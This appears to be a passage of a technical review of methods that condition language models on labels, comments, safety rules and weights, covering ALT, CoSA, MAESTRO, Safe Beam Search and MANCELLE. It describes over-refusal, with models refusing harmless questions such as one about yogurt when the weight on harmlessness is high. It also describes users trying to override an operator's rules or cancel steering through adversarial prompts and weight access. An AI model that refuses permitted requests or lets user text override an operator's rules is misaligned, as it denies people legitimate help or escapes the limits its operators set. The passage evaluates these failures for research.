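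A change in the scorer may also explain some of it. Google updates Perspective over time. When ALT's developers retested the same Quark model, its toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts) fell from 0.196 to 0.148. ALT's training labels came from the newer version of Perspective and Quark's from an older one, so a test with the newer version favors ALT. The developers also report 62% less toxicity for ALT than for PPO, but they took PPO's figure from the older version.

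For summaries, the developers trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Reddit posts. A reward model ranked 96 summaries of each post, and the ranks became labels from "Excellent" to "Horrible". Ranking within each post, which the developers call crucial, keeps a difficult post from lowering the labels of all its summaries. "Excellent" is still a relative label, though, given to the best fifth of a post's summaries.

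| Method | Average reward score | GPT-4 preferred it to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.89 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | – |
| Quark, ranked within each post | 3.52 | 36% |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% |
| ALT with free-form feedback | 2.82 | 33% |

The reward model that supplied the labels scored Quark above PPO, but GPT-4, an independent scorer, rated PPO clearly better. ALT matched PPO in GPT-4's ratings, with summaries about a third shorter. ALT used 19,000 training prompts to PPO's 116,000, but it sampled 96 summaries per prompt, about 1.8 million in all, so it doesn't necessarily use less computation.

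In the dialogue task, GPT-3.5 read each reply of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and labelled it "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". Over 20 rounds, replies in the top category rose by 49% and harmful ones fell by 50%, according to GPT-3.5. The developers also trained a model on the same judgements written as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". That model became less harmful by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer. Since GPT-3.5 supplied the judgements in both cases, this comparison is better evidence than the toxicity result that words work better than numbers.

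However, the ordinary wording of the four labels can mislead an operator who requests one, because each label means whatever GPT-3.5 inferred from the examples in its instructions. In one example, a refusal to explain how to kill someone is labeled "Harmless and helpful". In another, a user asks about slashing tires, and a confused reply checking whether they mean car maintenance is labeled "Harmful".

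#### Free-form feedback

The developers then had GPT-3.5 comment on summaries in its own words. For each summary, it wrote an analysis, a score from 0 to 3, and a sentence about accuracy, coverage and coherence. The sentence became the label. After six rounds, the summaries scored slightly below the starting model's, and GPT-4 preferred them 51% of the time, no better than chance.

The developers suspect that longer feedback is less consistent, and they saw GPT-3.5 contradict itself about the same summary, even though the instructions capped the feedback at one sentence of ten words. Their printed examples also suggest that comments on better and worse summaries share most of their words, so the model has to learn from small differences in phrasing. One summary with 2 points received the comment "Lacks coverage depth but coherent and accurate", and one with 1 point received "Lacks coverage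 and details, coherent but vague".

### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues had more success with free-form comments, using a stronger model and a stronger critic. Their feedback-conditional policy writes an answer given a problem and a comment. As with the "good" label, Bayes' rule gives the ideal version, which weights each answer's original probability by the probability that the critic would write that comment about it. Nobody can calculate this second probability for a human critic, but training uses only the ordinary next-token loss on answers paired with the comments they received.

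In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B writes eight answers to each math problem. Luo and colleagues drop the problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comments on every answer. Qwen2.5-7B then trains on each answer, with the comment placed before the problem.

In the online stage, the program draws a favorable comment from a pool and puts it in the prompt. The model writes four answers, GPT-5-nano writes a new comment on each, and the model trains on each answer with its new comment. If the comment in the prompt was "Correct and clear" but an answer contains a slip, the new comment might be "Clear, but the second step is wrong", and the model learns the answer as an example of the new comment. Quark likewise gives a poor output a label that matches its actual quality.

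The loss contains no score, as the paper's title indicates, but scores still affect the data. Correctness determines which answers enter the offline stage, and GPT-5-nano's numerical ratings determine which comments count as favorable.

Luo and colleagues compared the method with fine-tuning on correct answers only and with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that RC-GRPO builds on. The figures are average accuracy on five math tests and three general reasoning tests.

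| Training | Math | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The complete method matches the best score-based training, but its leads of 0.3 points are too small to show that it is better. Two of the math tests have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either would raise the five-test average by 0.7 points. GRPO was also trained on GPT-5-nano's ratings, although a program can check most math answers exactly. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same critic, and GRPO might do better with exact checking.

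Comment quality mattered moderately. In a smaller setup, the model scored 35.3% on math with comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with comments in the style of a casual user. Training the model to predict the comment from the answer, the reverse of the method, cut accuracy to 9.1%.

#### Different comments in the prompt

Luo and colleagues tested whether the comment controls the answer by running 500 math problems with each of four different comments in the prompt.

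| Comment in the prompt (shortened) | Correct answers | Answers containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear, concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The base model solved 63.8% of these problems. After training, the model did much worse than that when given the negative comment and somewhat better when given the positive one. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored between 76% and 78% regardless of the comment and never wrote code.

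Three of the comments call the answer accurate or correct, yet accuracy falls from 68.5% to 53.9% among them. When the comment mentions "superfluous code", the model usually includes the code but often gets the answer wrong. Under an ideal feedback-conditional policy, every part of the comment restricts the answer, so this is a tracking error on one part of the request, unless GPT-5-nano praised many wrong answers in training. An overall verdict on whether the output "fits the comment" would hide this error, so an operator has to check each part separately.

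Requests for conciseness made the loss unstable in the online stage. Short answers received comments that praised their brevity, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. When Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer.

### Mistaken critiques

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained on whole critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, including those that are wrong. Their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, treats ALT and the feedback-conditional policy as leading examples of this approach. They base the warning on earlier research into sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, and do not test it on either method.

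If the critic calls a wrong answer correct during training, the model learns it as an example of a correct answer. Even an ideal policy inherits the critic's errors, because it favors the answers the critic would call correct. Luo and colleagues ask only that feedback be "non-deceptive", but an honest critic can still be wrong, as GPT-3.5's contradictions in the ALT experiment show.

A comment in the prompt could also lead the model to a wrong answer. Suppose the answer to a problem is 15 and a user supplies the comment "Correct, rightly concludes that the result is 12". Answers ending in 12 are the most likely to get such a comment, so a well-trained model should favor them. The fall to 17.1% shows how far a comment can pull the model from the right answer, although that comment openly described bad work and made no false claim. A more direct test would be to supply comments that praise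 specific wrong results and count how often the model adopts those results.

### Safety rules in the prompt

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (CoSA; Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of safety rules as the label. Training gives most chat models a single safety policy, which may be too strict for a game studio that needs violent dialogue and too loose for a publisher of children's books. CoSA trains one model to follow whatever rules appear in its system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation.

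The training data use eight categories of risk, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. GPT-4o marks the risks that each training question raises. Each question is then paired with four rule sets: one allows no categories, one allows only some of the question's risks, one allows all of them plus others, and one allows a set that only partly overlaps with them. The same question thus appears under rules that permit an answer and rules that forbid it. Ten templates turn the 256 possible combinations of categories into 2,560 written rule sets.

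GPT-4o and a copy of it without safety training write several answers to each question, and GPT-4o judges which risks each answer contains. An answer's error score increases by 0.1 for each allowed risk, 3 for each forbidden risk, and 1 if it fails to address the question. In one example, the rules allow financial crime and the question is about stealing someone's identity. Instructions for doing so contain financial crime (0.1) and a privacy violation (3), so they score 3.1. A refusal scores 1 and is preferred. If the rules had also allowed privacy violations, the instructions would have scored 0.2 and been preferred to the refusal.

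The model first trains on the better answers, then on 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The second stage uses direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

#### Who may change the rules

People could misuse a model that will explain identity theft when its rules permit it, so Zhang and colleagues restrict who may write the rules. Safety experts at the customer's organization submit a rule set, which the model provider reviews and changes if necessary. End users get an interface with the approved rules already in place and cannot access the system prompt.

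A user could still try to insert new rules in an ordinary message. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that the model stayed safe on four general benchmarks. Those tests used a plain system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"), so they don't measure whether a user can override a customer's rules.

#### One request under two rule sets

The rule sets that Zhang and colleagues print include one from an imagined game studio and one from an imagined publisher of children's books for Arab and Islamic countries. The studio allows graphic scenes of war, including blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. The publisher allows only general mentions of historical wars and heroism in battle, without violent detail.

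Suppose a writer at each company asks for a scene from a famous battle that shows the wounded and the dead. The CoSA-Score, the method's measure, multiplies judgements of helpfulness and compliance. The judge rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, ignoring the rules. Compliance is +1 if the answer obeys the rules and −1 if it breaks them. The helpfulness values below are illustrative.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Score, game studio | Score, publisher |
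|---|---|---|---|
| Bloody scene with bodies on the field | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Bloody scene with a severed arm | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Soldiers' courage, no injuries described | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The publisher's best answer scores only 0.4 even though it obeys the rules perfectly, because the writer asked for something the rules forbid. The highest possible score therefore depends on the rules and the questions, so comparing the studio's score with the publisher's would mean little.

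Even under a single rule set, models that break the rules at very different rates can have the same average score. A model that answers 40 requests in 100 perfectly and refuses the rest scores 0.40, as does a model that answers 70 perfectly and breaks the rules, just as helpfully, in the other 30. An operator therefore also needs to know the rate of rule-breaking, and has to declare any safety limit on it separately.

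The publisher also states in its rules that the list is not exhaustive. A judge who gets a case outside the list has to guess what the publisher would want, and two careful judges may disagree.

#### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 3,200 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The comparison model had no CoSA training, but its prompt included the same rules and five examples of good answers. Some of the rule sets allowed kinds of risk that the CoSA training had left out.

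| Model and rules | CoSA-Score | Helpful, obeys rules | Helpful, breaks rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, familiar risks | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| CoSA training, familiar risks | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Prompt only, new risks | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSA training, new risks | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training roughly doubled the share of helpful answers within the rules, but also more than doubled the share that broke them. By the CoSA-Score, this is a clear improvement, but an operator who weighs one violation more heavily than ten helpful answers would not consider it one.

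GPT-4o judged these results, but it had also written and labelled the training answers. A smaller test, CoSApien, has five detailed rule sets with 40 questions each, and one person rated all the answers, independently of GPT-4o. The trained model was helpful within the rules on 77% of the questions and broke the rules on 8%, or 16 of 200. The comparison model, a different version of Llama with rules and examples in its prompt, was helpful within the rules on 64.5% and broke them on 23.5%. Both models had the most trouble with requests that the rules only partly allow, such as a request for a battlefield scene with racist jokes, where the right response is to write the scene without the jokes. Only 21 of the 200 questions were like this.

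GPT-4o itself, with the rules in its prompt, rarely broke them (0.8%) but gave a helpful, compliant answer only 32.8% of the time. All these results come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence about how well current models follow rules given only in the prompt.

### Weights and target levels

Percentages in a prompt can be weights on objectives rather than numerical targets. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, present MAESTRO, a method that trains a model on instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. In training, separate reward models score a reply for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the reward is the sum of the two scores weighted by these percentages.

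The instruction "70% harmless, 30% helpful" sets the weights for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness. Suppose the model can either refuse a question, which scores 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, or answer it with a warning, which scores 1 on both. The refusal's weighted score is 0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · (−1) = 1.1 and the answer's is 1.0, so the refusal is better. At equal weights, the refusal's score falls to 0.5 while the answer's stays at 1.0, so the answer is better.

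On a harder question, the best available reply at 70/30 might have a harmlessness score of −1, and it would follow the instruction just as well as the refusal with a score of 2. No single reply can violate "70% harmless" because the instruction doesn't set a required score. SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context put a score for each objective in the prompt, so anyone with the scorer can compare the requested scores with the reply's actual scores.

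The effect of the percentage also depends on the scale of the reward models' scores. If the helpfulness model gave scores twice as large, the refusal in the example would earn 0.8 at 70/30 and the answer 1.3, so the same instruction would favor the answer instead of the refusal.

#### What an operator can still test

A weight does make a prediction about averages over many prompts. Let H(a) and U(a) be the average harmlessness and helpfulness of the replies when harmlessness has weight a. If the model really maximises the weighted sum, its replies at weight a must do at least as well by that weighting as its replies at any other weight b:

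a · H(a) + (1 − a) · U(a) ≥ a · H(b) + (1 − a) · U(b)

The same holds with a and b exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives

(a − b) · [(H(a) − U(a)) − (H(b) − U(b))] ≥ 0

As the weight on harmlessness rises, harmlessness minus helpfulness cannot fall. Harmlessness cannot fall either, because helpfulness would then have to fall at least as much, and the replies from the lower weight would be better on both.

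A trained model only approximates this ideal, so an operator can run two checks. First, average harmlessness should rise, or at least not fall, as the weight on harmlessness increases. Second, replies written at 70/30 should score higher than replies written at 30/70 when the scorer applies the 70/30 weights to both.

Lee and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at eleven weightings of two objectives. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed some at 0% harmless, added advice about licenses and local laws at 50%, and refused to answer at 100%. Its weighted score on one set of questions, averaged over the weightings, was 1.32, compared with 1.12 for the best competing method. A model that ignored the weights but improved on both objectives would also score well, so this measure does not isolate the effect of the weights. None of their four summary measures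 directly tests whether raising an objective's weight raises the score for that objective, although their plots of the two average scores show the trade-off.

MAESTRO's main novelty is how it chooses weightings during training. With a fixed sampling distribution, the model trains little on some difficult weightings, and which ones are difficult depends on the objectives. Sampling mostly near equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO keeps shifting its sampling toward the weightings where the current model scores lowest. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models, one per weighting.

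Changing an objective's weight sometimes has no effect, and the cause may be the objectives rather than the model. When the objectives were the quality and faithfulness of summaries, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every weighting. Models trained separately for each weighting also differed only slightly. The two reward models ranked summaries almost independently of each other, so there was little to trade off.

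Whether a model passes can also depend on the scorer. Lee and colleagues rescored the same replies with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead of the other methods, and Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. On one dataset, however, models trained by every method refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, when the weight on harmlessness was high. The original harmlessness scorer rewarded these refusals, but the independent one penalised them. With the independent scorers, both harmlessness and helpfulness got worse as the weight rose through the upper half of its range. This did not happen on a dataset of harmful questions, where refusing is usually right.

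## Labelling text during pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, mostly from the web. That text includes insults, private phone numbers and careless code. Developers who don't want the model to write such things can delete them from the data, or label them so that the model learns from them but produces similar text only on request.

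Deleting objectionable text also discards the useful facts and grammar around it, and can make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on unfiltered pages and another only on pages that scored 0. Both models then received the same safety fine-tuning and a short round of training on math problems. Afterward, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time with the unfiltered model and 43.8% of the time with the filtered one. A model that has never seen harmful text may have trouble recognizing a harmful request.

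The argument for labelling early is that later corrections don't last. Fine-tuning typically uses about 1% of a model's training tokens, and large models are slow to forget what they learned from the rest. In the same experiment, training on the math problems, which were unrelated to safety, nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests for the model pretrained on unfiltered pages.

### A label on every sentence

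The "good" and "bad" tokens in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* work like CTRL's control codes, but they are based on an automatic score instead of the source of the text. In the paper's experiments, labels worked much better on single sentences or lines of code than on whole documents. If a forum page has nine harmless sentences and one insult, a filter that judges whole pages must either discard the harmless sentences or keep the insult. With a label on each sentence, only the insult gets the "bad" token.

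They tried three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

| Task | Scorer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic language | Detoxify, a classifier | Probability that a sentence is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, a detection program | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character |
| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | pycodestyle, a code checker | Style violations per character |

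For each task they trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. One model had the ordinary next-token loss. The others used the scores in five different ways:

- **Conditional training** puts a "good" or "bad" token before each segment.
- **Filtering** drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest to make up the same number of tokens.
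- **Unlikelihood training** treats good segments normally but adds −α · log(1 − p) to the loss for each token of a bad segment, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The model is thus pushed away from the bad text.
- **Reward-weighted regression** gives segments with better scores more weight, as Hu and colleagues later did in fine-tuning.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same after subtracting a prediction of the score, so that a segment gains weight only if it is better than expected.

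Each finished model wrote 4,096 passages without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, a fall of 92%. To check general ability, the researchers measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. On the toxicity task, conditional training had the lowest toxicity and the smallest distance from GPT-3 among the five methods. Filtering did better than conditional training on Python style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. The two regression methods barely reduced the unwanted text, and unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity.

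Conditional training also roughly matched ordinary training on language benchmarks, though its samples were slightly less varied. It did worse on programming problems, where only filtering matched ordinary training.

The scorers that labelled the training text also scored the samples, so these results measure tracking error, not the accuracy of the scorers. This matters most for personal information, because Scrubadub counts any person's name, including a president's. Text labelled "good" has few names and numbers but may still contain private information.

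The researchers then ran ten rounds of an automated search for prompts that would bring out the unwanted text. The conditional model's scores for toxicity and personal information stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But its scores were still rising after the tenth round, so the label had made failures rarer but had not capped their rate.

#### Early labels or more labels

To compare this with fine-tuning, the researchers took ordinary models partway through pretraining and used the scores only for the remaining text. All the models saw the same text in the same order. For personal information, the results were:

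| When training with scores began | Tokens trained with scores | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.3 billion | 0.0013 |
| After half the text | 1.7 billion | 0.0018 |
| After nine-tenths of the text | 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

The conditional model also needed ten rounds of the prompt search to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one round. Even the shortest fine-tuning run here used 10% of the training text, far more than usual, so the gap could be larger in practice.

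But an earlier start also meant more labelled text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. That would require labelling the same number of tokens early in one model's training and late in another's. The researchers mention that Google got good results on toxicity for PaLM 2 with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data, which is some evidence that labels needn't cover everything.

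### A web address as the label

Labelling text doesn't always require a scorer. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name of the source website before each document, much as CTRL did with its control codes. Their method, MeCo, includes the domain names for the first 90% of training and uses plain text for the last 10%. A model trained without that last stage came to depend on the domain names. When tested without them, it averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

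The main aim of MeCo was to make training more efficient. A 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model scored 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens, and an ordinary model needed 240 billion to match it.

The addresses also affected safety. Gao and colleagues repeated the toxicity test from 2023, scoring 4,096 passages with Detoxify. When they started each passage from "en.wikipedia.org", the MeCo model's toxicity was several times lower than an ordinary model's without an address. Nobody had labelled the training text for toxicity, so Detoxify was an independent scorer. This makes the result better evidence than an equally large drop in a model trained on Detoxify's own labels.

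The likely explanation is that Wikipedia articles seldom insult anyone. This also limits how useful the address is, because it brings in the subjects, tone and structure of an encyclopedia, which an operator who wants a polite joke has no reason to want. The passages also had no prompt, so the model was free to pick a harmless subject. The test doesn't show what the address would do in a conversation with a hostile user.

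Addresses changed accuracy too. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model got 54.7% right with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Invented addresses such as "www.factquizmaster.com" also helped slightly, so the model had learned something from the words in the addresses, not just a list of sites.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every web address with a random string, the benchmark average stayed at 56.7%. The efficiency gain therefore seems to come from information about which documents belong together. But the words in the address matter for control, because nobody could make up a useful new address for a model trained on random strings.

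Gao and colleagues did not study fine-tuning after pretraining, so it is unclear how much of the effect would survive in a chat model.

### A warning inside the text

Maini and colleagues insert a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at a random 5% of positions in harmful training text, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, and nobody requests it at generation time. If the model learned this perfectly, the probability of the tag coming next would be about 5% of the probability that the text is harmful. That would be near 5% in the middle of a threat, about 2.5% when the text is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and close to zero in a recipe.

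Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this probability as a warning signal. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search adds a check at every step:

1. Extend each candidate by one token in several ways.
2. Find the probability that the tag would come next after each extension.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
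4. Keep the most probable candidates among the rest.

Suppose four extensions have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the tag's probability after each is 4%, 0.2%, 1.5% and 0.1%. Ordinary beam search with room for one candidate would keep the first. Safe Beam Search discards the first and third and keeps the second.

The check is relative, like a quantile label in Quark. It always discards the half of the extensions that it ranks as more harmful, so it can discard harmless extensions and keep harmful ones. An operator with a declared safety limit would still need to test the finished text against that limit.

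The tag was one of several changes Maini and colleagues made. They also had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to explain the dangers or history involved. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short lessons on ethics. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the math training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
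|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With lessons on ethics added | 20.0% |
| With the tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

None of this noticeably hurt the average on general benchmarks, which was 42.8% with unfiltered pages and 42.9% with all the added texts.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only during fine-tuning, after standard pretraining. Harmful requests then succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when the tag was there from the start. This comparison seems to overstate the benefit of early labelling. If "standard pretraining" means training on the unfiltered pages, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the late-tag model also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, which by themselves lower the rate to 20.0%. On that reading,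 the tag lowered the rate by about 12 points in pretraining and 9 in fine-tuning. The early tag still did better in proportion, cutting the rate by more than half instead of by about a quarter.

#### When to start

Several of the same researchers later tested when to introduce the tags, rewritten pages and refusals. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced them at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model saw only safe pages.

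The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With Safe Beam Search, the earliest start was safest. With ordinary sampling, immediately after pretraining, the safest models were those that started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe pages. After further training on math, starting at 0% or 20% was better.

A later start means fewer tagged pages, so the amount of labelled text can't explain why a later start sometimes gave a safer model. The results support early labelling mainly for developers who will use the label when generating text. Sam and colleagues also found that an earlier start made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's internal activity, which fits the advantage of starting early when using Safe Beam Search.

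### MANCELLE: a label the text cannot overwrite

Labels such as "good" tokens, web addresses and warning tags are in the same stream as the text they label. A user who can write enough of that stream can weaken the label's effect. Castillo and colleagues designed MANCELLE to carry the label in a separate channel.

The reason is the one in their Wikipedia and Reddit example: an ordinary model's prediction depends on its guess about the kind of text it is continuing. If f is some property of the upcoming text, such as its tone, the probability of the next token xₜ is

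p(xₜ | context) = Σ_f p(xₜ | context, f) · p(f | context)

The last factor, p(f | context), is that guess. Suppose the chance of an insult as the next word is 0.1% in a friendly reply and 20% in a hostile one. In a calm conversation, the model might put the chance of a hostile reply at 1%, which makes an insult about 0.3% likely. After a long quarrel, that estimate might rise to 60%, which raises the chance of an insult to about 12%. The model has drifted because the people writing the context controlled p(f | context).

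If the operator sets f to "friendly" instead, that factor drops out, and in this example the chance of an insult stays at 0.1%. In reality the first factor also depends on the context, so a quarrel could still have some effect, but setting f removes one way the text can change the model's behavior.

#### Extracting labels from the text

A developer who pretrains on a short list of labels and later needs another one has to pretrain again. Castillo and colleagues wanted labels that could describe almost any target, so they took them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable subject or style. Theirs had 65,536 features from Gemma 3, a small Google model. They used a language model to remove the unclear features, merged the remaining ones that had similar meanings, and were left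 with 844 labels.

They cut 54 billion tokens of educational web text into segments of about 256 tokens and ran Gemma on each segment separately. They then gave each segment a list of labels for strongly present features and another for absent ones, usually with about a dozen labels in each.

A label is useful in training only if it adds something to the context. Castillo and colleagues express this as a difference between two entropies, where entropy measures how uncertain the next segment Y is:

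H(Y | context) − H(Y | context, F) = I(Y; F | context)

Here F is the set of labels, and the right-hand side is the information they add. If the context leaves two equally likely subjects and the labels settle which one comes next, they add one bit. They add nothing when the context already makes the subject obvious, so the model has no reason to use them. This is why the researchers splice unrelated passages together at 15% of the boundaries between segments. When an article on volcanoes turns into a recipe, the model can predict the change only from the labels. In a small version of the model, splicing raised the strength of steering by 12% at the highest setting.

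#### Two networks

MANCELLE has an encoder that processes the labels and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every layer, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder. A user's message can influence the decoder, but it can't alter the encoder's representation of a label the operator has set.

Operators will rarely want to choose labels for every segment, so the decoder also learns to predict which features the next segment will have. During generation, the program feeds the strongest and weakest predictions back to the encoder as labels. To steer the text, an operator blends their own labels with these predictions at a chosen strength.

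Self-predicted labels bring back part of the original problem. Castillo and colleagues show that the decoder predicts these labels from the context, so they add no information to it. After a quarrel, the model may predict hostile features and then follow its own prediction. The separate channel protects a label that an operator has set, but it is much less useful when the operator lets the model predict the label. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might manipulate the predictions through the text, though they expect this to require access to the model's weights.

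#### How strongly the labels steer

In the main test, the model had to answer a question while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as connections in electrical circuits. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The operator's labels came either from 144 example texts, half of which contained the concept, or from a one-sentence description.

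| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B, concept in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on prompts with concepts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, concept in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| MANCELLE-400M, labels from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
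| Control of the same size, concept in the prompt | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

Pythia is an open research model similar to MANCELLE-3B in size and amount of training. With only a prompt, it included the concept much less often. After fine-tuning on the conversations Castillo and colleagues wrote for MANCELLE, with the concept stated in the prompt, it beat MANCELLE on all three ratings. They point out that Pythia had an advantage because its test prompts had the same form as its training prompts. Even so, steering this strong doesn't require labels in pretraining. A second version of Pythia, fine-tuned on a SteerLM-style list of attributes, scored 1.13 for the concept.

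Qwen's and MANCELLE's concept scores did not differ reliably, and Qwen's replies were far more fluent. Qwen had also trained on more than twenty times as many tokens.

The cleanest comparison is with the 400-million-parameter control, which had the same text and training procedure but no labels or encoder. MANCELLE-400M's concept score was twice the control's. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the separate encoder, because no comparison model was pretrained with the same labels in its ordinary text stream.

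The strength setting is hard to adjust precisely because its effect rises unevenly. With labels from examples, MANCELLE-3B's concept score was 0.27 with no steering, 0.37 at strength 3, 1.00 at strength 5 and 1.31 at strength 6, the maximum. Descriptions also fail when they contain a negation. When the researchers described the absence of a concept, the model wrote more about it. Reversing the labels for the concept itself worked, so an operator who wants less violence can derive labels for violence and reverse them.

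#### Adversarial prompts

Castillo and colleagues next tested whether a user could cancel the steering. In the first two tests, the adversary could only add text to the user's message. In the third, it also had access to the model's weights and could optimize an input that did not have to correspond to real words.

| Model and method | Concept score kept, first test | Steered concepts lost, second test | Concept score kept, third test |
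|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 85% | 21 of 47 | about 34% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, concept in the prompt | 26% | 37 of 39 | about half or less |

A user's counter-instruction removes most of the prompted model's steering because both it and the operator's instruction are text in the prompt. Qwen's replies became more fluent as the concept disappeared from them.

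Whether MANCELLE outscores the fine-tuned Pythia depends on the strength of the attempt to override the label. Pythia started with a higher score and still led after the first test, 1.41 to 1.23, but MANCELLE led after the second, 1.33 to 1.14, and the third, 1.06 to 0.56. An operator who expects only casual attempts might do just as well with fine-tuning.

At 400 million parameters, MANCELLE ended these tests with concept scores between 1.25 and 1.50, while the control never ended above 0.83. The control kept about the same share of its original score, but its steering was weak to begin with.

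All the concepts were subjects or writing styles. A label can keep a model writing about electrical circuits despite a user's objections, which is encouraging for safety, but nobody has yet shown that a "harmless" label would work as well against a user who wants harmful text. Harmlessness also depends on what the reply would help someone do, which may be harder to capture in features of the text.

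#### What it costs

MANCELLE-3B scored 0.317 on a combined set of benchmarks, compared with 0.338 for Pythia and 0.431 for Qwen. Castillo and colleagues blame the gap with Pythia on having repeated their training text almost ten times. Repetition can't explain the gap at 400 million parameters, where MANCELLE-400M scored 0.154 and the control, trained on the same text for the same number of steps, scored 0.221. MANCELLE-400M solved 2 of 164 programming problems, compared with 17 for the control. Two model sizes are too few to show whether this penalty shrinks in larger models.

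Annotation also takes a lot of computation. Extracting the features took 5 to 10% of the computing budget, and the share was that low only because the researchers reused the same text so often. For a dataset without repetition, they estimate that extraction would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a topic for each document, which took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as training their model. A small classifier like Detoxify needs much less computation, and using web addresses as labels needs none.

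The separate channel gives little protection against someone who can change the model's internal states while it runs. Such changes could remove 39% of MANCELLE's concept score while leaving at least 80% of its fluency, compared with 11% of the prompted Qwen's concept score. In a variant of the third test that let the adversary set more of the model's internal inputs directly, MANCELLE kept only 29% of its concept score. The protection is therefore most useful in a hosted service, where users can only send text, and least useful in a model whose weights anyone can download.

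## Choosing a target the model can deliver

A conditioned model learns which outputs went with each label in its training data. Some of those outputs got their label partly by chance, so producing them again may not give the same result.
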